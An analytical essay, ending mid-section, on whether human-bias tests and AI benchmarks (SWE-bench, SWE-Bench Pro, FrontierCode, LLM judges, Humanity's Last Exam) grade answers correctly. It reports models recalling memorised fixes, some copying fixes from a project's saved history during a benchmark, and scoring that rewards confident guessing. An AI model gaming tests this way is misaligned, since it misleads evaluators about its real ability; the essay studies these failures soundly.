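One argument for the classical rules is that people who break them will be worse off. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap, a trader can repeat the same three swaps and collect money each time. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) summarizes a 2016 literature search by Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig for evidence of such harm. More than 100 studies reported circular preferences, but none showed that anyone could be exploited this way. More than 1,000 studies found that people reversed their preferences when the method of asking changed, but the reversals and the resulting losses largely disappeared once people got financial feedback or others traded against them. The search found little or no evidence linking illogical judgments to lower income, worse health or shorter lives.

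Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. A short laboratory study is also poorly suited to detecting effects on lifespan. He still takes the result as a sign of what he calls the *bias bias*, researchers' tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no demonstrable error.

Gigerenzer's own article also describes an error that could clearly harm patients. Only 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer when they were given the figures as conditional probabilities. After they were trained to convert these into counts of women, 87% could. This shows, as Gigerenzer argues, that people can learn to reason well. But before the training, most of these doctors could have misinformed a patient about her risk of cancer, and defending their answers as suited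 to some other environment would not have helped her.

### When to blame the standard

A critic who says that the standard is wrong and the person is right should be able to show three things. The person's environment, or the one they had reason to believe they were in, must differ from the one the standard assumes, and the critic must be able to say how. The behavior must get better results there than the behavior the standard recommends. And when that feature of the environment changes, the behavior should change with it. (A miscalculated standard, as with the hot hand, needs no such case against it.)

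The claim that a choice is rational in some environment is testable only if its defender names the environment in advance and predicts what people will do in a different one. Otherwise the defender can excuse any choice by inventing beliefs and payoffs that would make it the best one. A defender could say that a child who eats the marshmallow at once doesn't trust the adult, that one who waits does, and that one who gives up after six minutes has revised an estimate. Even a child who throws the marshmallow on the floor could be said to come from a place where strangers hand out bad food.

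The marshmallow experiments meet two of the requirements. The experimenters themselves controlled whether the adults were reliable, and the children's waiting times changed accordingly in both studies. Neither study measured whether children who eat early do better when adults break promises, so that part of the case rests on the calculation above. In the Linda problem, the proposed difference is between an ordinary conversation and an exercise in probability. People's answers do change when the question is clearly mathematical, but they would also change if the clearer wording merely helped people avoid a mistake. It is also hard to say what would count as a better result, because Linda is imaginary.

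The evidence against the standard is better in two other cases. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, participants read a sketch that sounded like an engineer. The experimenters had made it up, but they told participants they had drawn it at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Participants gave those numbers too little weight. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues had participants draw descriptions from a real urn, the participants largely did take the numbers into account.

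The other case concerns overconfidence in general knowledge. Someone asked whether Rome or New York is further south may pick Rome because it is warmer. Warmth is usually a good clue, but it fails for this pair, and a quiz full of such pairs makes sensible people look overconfident. Gigerenzer cites an analysis of 130 studies by the psychologist Peter Juslin and colleagues, in which overconfidence disappeared across the 35 studies that had sampled their questions at random. People's confidence was about right for the questions they would typically meet. The marshmallow and Linda experiments lack this kind of evidence about results.

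A change in behavior isn't enough. The gynecologists' answers also went from mostly wrong to mostly right when the presentation changed, though the cancer risk stayed the same.

### Testing language models for human biases

Researchers now give similar problems to language models. The models tested below are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are dated, but the scoring rules can be examined on their own.

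In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, collecting more than 2.8 million responses from 220 scenario templates. On average, between 17.8% and 57.3% of a model's answers counted as biased. Some of the standards for judging bias are sound. In one example, a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate is better than one with an 83% success rate, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

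Other examples are doubtful, such as the one for representativeness bias. One of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress pants and a shirt. A model that picks the second as the therapist counts as biased, on the grounds that either is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of occupation. Suppose that 30% of electricians and 1% of therapists wear overalls, and that 50% of therapists and 10% of electricians dress like the second person. Then the second person is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.01), or 150, times as likely as the first to be the therapist. In the engineer experiment, people erred by neglecting the numbers of engineers and lawyers in favor of a description. Here there is one of each occupation, so the numbers favor neither person and the answer should depend on the clothes.

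Knipper and colleagues illustrate prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, with a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count a model that takes the sure 100 as biased. But Savage's theory doesn't require anyone to maximize average coins. Someone who needs 100 coins today should take the sure thing, just as a courier with a deadline should take the reliable detour. Models did worst on a set of scenarios that included those for these two biases, so some of the reported bias may be sound reasoning that the test marks as wrong. Knipper and colleagues varied how much detail the prompts contained, but they treated more detail as a possible remedy for bias. The limitations they list concern the choice of biases and models, not the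 standards for judging bias.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines human questionnaires with economic games. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the benchmark counts defection as rational if the game is played once or a fixed number of times. If the game has no fixed end, the benchmark rewards players for getting a high payoff together. Models tended to score below humans when defection counted as rational, and above them in the group of cooperation games that includes the version with no fixed end. A general inclination to cooperate would help produce both results.

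Zhou and colleagues had each model play against copies of itself, which complicates the scoring further. Two copies given the same instructions will tend to make the same choice, so the likely outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should take this into account, and a model may not know that it faces a copy. Still, marking cooperation down in this setting assumes that one side of that dispute is right.

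In *CogBias*, a benchmark from April 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues come closer to checking their standards. They define bias as a departure from a computable answer, and give each problem to three models twice, with and without a feature meant to trigger the bias. For problems of judgment, however, the "correct" answer is whatever the model said without the trigger. A model therefore counts as accurate if it gives the same wrong answer twice, and as biased if it changes its answer because the added text contains relevant information. When the researchers told models to distrust their heuristics, accuracy on these problems fell by 4.4 percentage points. This means the models' answers moved further from the ones they gave without the trigger, but they may or may not have become worse.

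The same benchmark has a sounder test, in which models compare two items and then compare them again in the opposite order. Between 30% and 66% of the choices depended on which item came first. Defending the models would require showing that the lists they usually receive put the better item first, and that they stop favoring the first item when told that the order is random.

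## Software tests that reject working code

Checking an answer seems easier in programming than in the bias tests above, since one can run the code and see whether it works. Companies therefore compare their coding agents (AI systems that edit software on their own) on benchmarks that grade by running tests. The best known is SWE-bench, from 2023. But someone still has to decide what the tests check, and the people who wrote SWE-bench's tests did not write them for a benchmark.

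### How one fix becomes the standard

Each SWE-bench task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or request that someone filed on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their code. A developer submitted a fix, usually with new tests, as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers merged it into the code. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix, called a *patch*.

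The agent never sees the tests used to grade its patch. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, these tests come in two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch patches that break something else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets.

The problem is mostly with the first set. Its tests were written to confirm that one particular fix worked, and the people who wrote them had no reason to allow for a different one. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether he is missing something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the maintainers had decided to retire it, and the test requires a warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion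 the agent can't read. Like the dispatcher's software with its two approved routes, the test excludes other solutions that nobody had evaluated.

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove tasks whose tests reject working code. They had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer thought the tests might well reject valid solutions. That figure is probably too high, because one objection was enough to exclude a task. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

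### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best models were passing about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

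In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too *narrow*, meaning that they enforced details of how the original developer had written the fix. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue was a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes that record what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer wrote a helper function for this called `get_annotation`. The test file begins by importing that function, but its name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with any other name, the import fails and Python stops before running any of the tests, even if the diagrams are correct.

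In another 18.8% the tests were too *wide*: they checked for things the task description doesn't ask for. Sympy, a mathematics library, has a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a evenly. With a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, for instance, both 0⁵ and a leave remainder 0, but the function doesn't return 0. The original pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often repaired the bug they had been told about and then failed on the other two. (The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had flaws of other kinds.)

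OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate would be 82 in 500, or 16%. For all 500 tasks, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models whether every reasonable fix that a competent developer might write from the issue would pass the tests. They counted a task as flawed only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already classified, this method caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks. The 30 best entries on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

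One flagged task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A form field for dates crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0" in that case, a requirement that isn't in the issue. A fix that returns whatever the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

The flagged tasks could also have a low pass rate because they are hard. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, and confirmed that the new versions still failed the old code and accepted the original fix. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that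 Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong in the same way, and the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two that had judged whether to flag them. Aggarwal and Hu treat the result as an upper limit, under which each of the top 30 entries failed at most 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks because of strict tests.

Some studies have found fewer false rejections. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI cites its earlier estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks had errors, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be nearly 20%. The maintainers also judged the patches by their own projects' standards,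 so they may have rejected some working patches for their style, which would make the tests' false rejections seem rarer than they are.

The patches METR used came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the weaker models' patches must often have failed because the code was wrong. As agents improve, bad tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose the tests for 50 of 500 tasks reject every independent fix. An agent that scores 50% has 250 failures, and bad tests cause a fifth of them. An agent that scores 85% has 75 failures, and bad tests cause 50 of them.

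### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had built it from successive versions of real projects, much like Verified, but they knew that strict tests could reject working code. They gave agents a list of requirements based on the tests, along with the names of any functions the tests would call. If a test expects an exact error message, the list includes it.

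When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, but part of it is probably due to the lists also helping an agent work out what to build. They also acknowledge that a correct solution may still fail the original tests.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents that could run the tests and read the surrounding code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter. OpenAI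 sorted the flaws into four kinds and gave narrow and wide tests new names.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (formerly "narrow") | The tests enforce details of implementation that the task doesn't state | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt (formerly "wide") | The tests enforce a requirement that the agent couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
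| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two. An agent that follows the instructions therefore fails.

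OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro is broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after five months, without naming a replacement. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it sells models that such benchmarks rank. But Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, flagged 35% of the same tasks. They had no set of known-good Pro tasks, so they couldn't measure their false-alarm rate on Pro.

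The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept almost any solution. Others require something the description leaves out, and a model can pass those only by guessing the requirement, inferring it from the code or having already learned it.

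### Passing from memory

Most of these projects are public, so the original fixes can end up in models' training data. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that the company had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote during the task that there was an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. It had recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

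OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task after seeing only its ID.

An agent that has memorized original fixes can outrank a better programmer. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests with an arbitrary hidden requirement. One agent can fix the bug in all 100 tasks, but it had no exposure to the original fixes and its code meets none of the hidden requirements, so it scores 80. A weaker agent can fix the bug in only 75 of the 80 tasks without a hidden requirement, but it has memorized the original fixes for 15 of the other 20, so it scores 90.

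The size of the effect on real leaderboards is uncertain. OpenAI says that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. Its examples show that models remember some fixes, but not how much this raises their scores. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the hidden details with and without access to the project's code, to help separate recall from inference.

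An agent can also look up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's saved history. Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off network access when it runs Verified, but this doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix it memorized in training.

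### Tests that accept broken code

Hidden tests also pass code that doesn't work. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the engineers chose low test coverage as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks found that lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Random sampling helps uncover lenient tests because an audit that starts from failed attempts will rarely find a test that everyone passes.

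That audit also found a test that is wrong. A developer of flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark uses tests from before the correction. Those tests require "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports many false acceptances on Verified. Of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, its stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). That is about 73 tasks per agent, more than the 33 to 60 that Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests would restore at most. The leading scores on Verified may therefore be too high overall, even though the benchmark's tests also reject a lot of working code. The two kinds of error fall on different patches and may not affect every agent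 equally, so they don't cancel out.

The stronger tests may also be too strict. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks, then ran the tests on correct and incorrect patches from a pool of more than 82,000. The tests from the agent that was best at catching incorrect patches accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so any flaws in those tests also affect these figures.

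### Grading by what maintainers would merge

Some newer benchmarks assess whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch rather than whether it works. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that had passed Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some patches had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had merged. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a first review, as a human contributor normally would.

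*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built around this question. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which cover faults that would lead a maintainer to refuse the patch, and a patch that fails one scores zero. The other criteria add to the score for qualities such as readable code.

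Two parts of the method deal with false rejection. When a patch uses different function names or error wording from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to the patch before they run. In the pylint task, it could have changed the name that the test file imports. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author must also write a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, to find criteria that are too loose. Lu and colleagues say that these steps reduce errors by 81%, but they describe the figure in one place as a reduction in false acceptances and in another as a reduction in both false acceptances and false rejections.

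Even so, FrontierCode rejects some code that works. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output would split those warnings in two. This would be a false rejection if the benchmark were only meant to test whether the program works today, but its stated goal is code that a maintainer would merge, and maintainers have good reason to care about later changes. *SWE-Gate* (2026) runs separate tests for whether a patch works and whether it meets a constraint taken from a code review.

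The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), depends less on past fixes. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers found mistakes in the original. It also has 43% more blockers. When it was released in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Some criteria cover requirements that the task doesn't state. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, the agent is expected to fix both.

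This looks a lot like the sympy task, whose wide tests also graded unstated work. Cognition argues that an agent can be expected to infer these requirements from the instructions and the code. That seems fair for a second copy of the same bug, which a careful programmer would look for, but not for two separate issues that shared a pull request with the first. Other cases will be less clear, and outsiders can't check them because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't learn the answers. Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is labeled "Not enough info".

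## Graders who know less than the system they grade

Developers can't run an answer about history or physics to see whether it works, so they grade it against a *key*, a list of reference answers usually written by experts. A correct answer can take many forms, so developers often have a language model, called a judge, decide whether an answer matches the key. The system under test may know more than the judge, the experts, or both.

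### Judges that overrule the key

A judge with an answer key only has to compare the answer it is grading with the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges still do this when the key contradicts the answer they would give if asked the question directly. The researchers took questions from four collections and replaced the right answer in the key with a wrong one. In one case, the key named the actor Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. For each question, they prepared one answer that matched the original key and one that matched the swapped key, then had 13 models grade both answers against both keys. A judge that follows its instructions passes whichever answer matches the key it was given.

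With the original key, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time on a set of science questions called SciQ. When the researchers replaced the key's answers with random ones from other questions, that fell to 49.8%. Rather than guessing, GPT-4o rejected most answers, including 86% of those that matched the swapped key and 85.5% of the true answers, which the key now contradicted. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, accepted 77% of the true answers even though the key contradicted them. GPT-5 followed the key much more closely and never lost as much as 3 points on any of the four collections.

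A randomly swapped answer such as Bing Russell can look like a clerical error, and a human grader might also hesitate to accept it. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write wrong but plausible answers. With these, GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points, depending on the collection. This second test is probably a better guide to ordinary grading, where an answer key that surprises the grader is rarely absurd.

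To check that the judges' own knowledge was responsible, the researchers took questions on which a judge disagreed with the original key and made a second key from the judge's answers. The difference in accuracy between the two keys almost disappeared. This fits their explanation but also limits it, because the original key contradicted the judge on these questions, yet the judge graded about as well with it. Perhaps the judge was unsure of its answer, or both answers were acceptable. In one example, the key's term for the separation of church and state was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism". Judges seem to overrule a key mainly when they hold a firm belief.

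The same pattern appears in one of the collections, which labels each question by how quickly its answer is likely to change. Swapped keys did the least damage on fast-changing facts and more on long-standing ones, presumably because a model has seen those repeated many times in training.

Better prompts helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the key cut its loss on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Showing it worked examples with swapped keys had almost no effect, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. A majority vote over several chains of reasoning did no better. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the key. With plausible swaps, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss in all four collections.

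The swapped keys were all deliberately false, so a judge that rejected Bing Russell went against its instructions but was right about the fact. The study therefore shows that judges overrule keys, but it doesn't show that they fail correct answers by doing so. That happens when the key is right and the judge is wrong, which is easily possible if a fact has changed since the judge's training. South Korea, for instance, split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on older text often state the obsolete standards. Such a model might fail an answer based on the new codes even if the key gave the current standard. Chae and colleagues had models answer questions rather than grade answers, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is greatest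 for rules that stood for many years before they changed.

A judge that strictly follows the answer key avoids this mistake, but it also marks correct answers wrong when the key is wrong. Given randomly swapped answer keys on SciQ, GPT-5 marked 92% of the true answers wrong, as its instructions required.

### Judges that rely on incomplete information

Judges sometimes defer to a source when they should check it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. They wrote answers to questions about which RFC specified something on a given date, and 48 of the answers cited an RFC that a newer one had already replaced. Four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, but no statement that one replaced the other.

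In some runs the judges also saw the older document's entry in a record of replacements. When the record was complete, they caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which left 24 replaced documents listed as still in force. All four judges caught fewer of the outdated citations to those 24 documents with the record than without it.

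| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Besides these false acceptances, the judges sometimes rejected correct answers. Some newer RFCs only amend an older one, which stays in force. Judges working from the texts alone sometimes mistook an amendment for a replacement and failed a correct answer. Each time, the two documents had nearly identical titles. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the wrong answers it had stopped catching, but the warning also brought back these false rejections.

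Judges overrule the answer key in one study but defer to the record in the other, and Shah and colleagues say they can't explain the deference. The difference may arise because a model knows who Mowgli's enemy is but doesn't firmly remember which RFC replaced which. The RFC experiment is also small and covers a single collection of documents.

Answer keys can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers to general-knowledge questions that a dataset had marked wrong because they didn't match its references, but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The researchers chose the 26 because the references failed on them, so the scores show how harsh the judges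 were in such cases but not how common the cases are. From a fresh sample, they estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks wrong are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong.

Feng and colleagues propose a grader that accepts an answer if it matches the key and otherwise looks up the facts. It searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence which evidence turns up. It gave correct answers an average score of 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 from judges that saw only the references. But it was more lenient towards wrong answers than the strictest of those judges, giving them an average of 0.073 instead of 0.027.

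### Errors in expert keys

Experts are sometimes wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Because the same formula can be written in many ways, *TheoPhysEval* supplies values for the physical quantities and grades agents on the resulting numbers, without a judge.

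OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. The researchers took these back to the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After they corrected these mistakes, all of Astra's disputed answers proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. The remaining problem, which no agent solved, was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

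They don't say how many solutions the experts corrected. They also seem to have found these errors only because Astra disagreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any wrong solution that Astra shared. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The best-studied case with a measured error rate is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the benchmark's 202 text-only physics questions. The benchmark's grader rejected every attempt on 98 questions. Physicists reviewed those 98 and concluded that 86 had a wrong answer key or a defective question, such as one that left out a necessary assumption. They found that the grader had rejected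 a correct answer in four more, and that the model was at fault in the remaining eight.

One of the wrong keys is easy to spot because it gives −√2 as the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine is never more than 1, so neither quantity can be negative, and neither can their ratio. The contributor had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last step, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

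On this count, at least 43% of the physics questions are defective. Other reviews of HLE have produced quite different figures:

- FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.
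- HLE's organizers then had experts check questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, certified only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Their categories of defect include formatting errors and faulty worked solutions, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys.

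The reviews covered different subjects and set different thresholds for calling a question defective, so they don't give a single error rate. The physics figure is also uncertain. Two people reviewed most of the 98 questions, and a third had to decide on 24 where they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Even if those 24 weren't counted as defective, at least 62 of the 202 questions, or 31%, would be. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have swayed them.

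HLE's selection method probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organizers tested every submission on several leading models and kept only questions that the models failed. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter lets the question through. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, along with all 50 bad ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers checked the questions afterwards, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to verify the answer in full.

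Answer keys for easier material can be wrong too. In a benchmark on calculating income tax, the instructions say that a certain line can't go below zero, but the program that generated the answer key didn't apply this limit. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 answers.

### Why the problem grows as systems improve

As systems improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong, as bad tests do in coding benchmarks. On TheoPhysEval, the weakest agent, GLM 5.3, missed 29 of the 50 problems even after the experts had corrected the key, so a few errors in the key would have made little difference to its score. But such errors accounted for all but one of Astra's apparent failures.

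Ansari and colleagues applied the same kind of review to three other physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol had one attempt per question on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics and up to five on the others.

| Benchmark | Questions | Marked wrong | Defective question or key | Correct answer rejected by grader | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
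| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections were the model's fault. Allowing five attempts helps keep that number low, because the model can correct its careless slips but not a wrong answer key. But on the two benchmarks that allowed a single attempt, the model was also at fault in only one of the 96 rejections. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the main problem was graders that compare formulas by fixed rules. One of them gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

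Nor is a strong system always right when it disagrees with the key. After Ansari and colleagues had removed the defective questions from HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of four attempts on 19 of the remaining 116. In one of them it correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, and then added up their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. Astra, working without internet access, rejected two of the TheoPhysEval problems as impossible, although both have solutions. An agent's complaint that a question is flawed is therefore a reason to check the question, but not enough to throw it out. (How much weight it deserves depends on how often the agent and the key are each wrong.)

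Disagreements between models and the answer key can at least show reviewers which answers to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reexamined every multiple-choice question on which at most one model agreed with the key, and found that the key was wrong on two questions from a high-school exam. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, had to write out full solutions. Several discovered their own mistakes that way, and others corrected their answers after seeing the models' replies.

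Correcting a wrong grade requires someone who can redo the work. In TheoPhysEval, the physicists who set the problems could settle their disputes with Astra because they were able to solve those problems themselves. If they had been unable to check their own solutions, Astra's correct answers would have stayed marked as wrong.

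## Scoring rules that punish admitting uncertainty

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark can penalize a sound strategy through its scoring rule. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. That is appropriate only if wrong answers do no harm. For most users they do some harm, because a person who gets a confident wrong answer may act on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after an "I don't know."

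Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring that punishes admitting uncertainty helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why guessing pays

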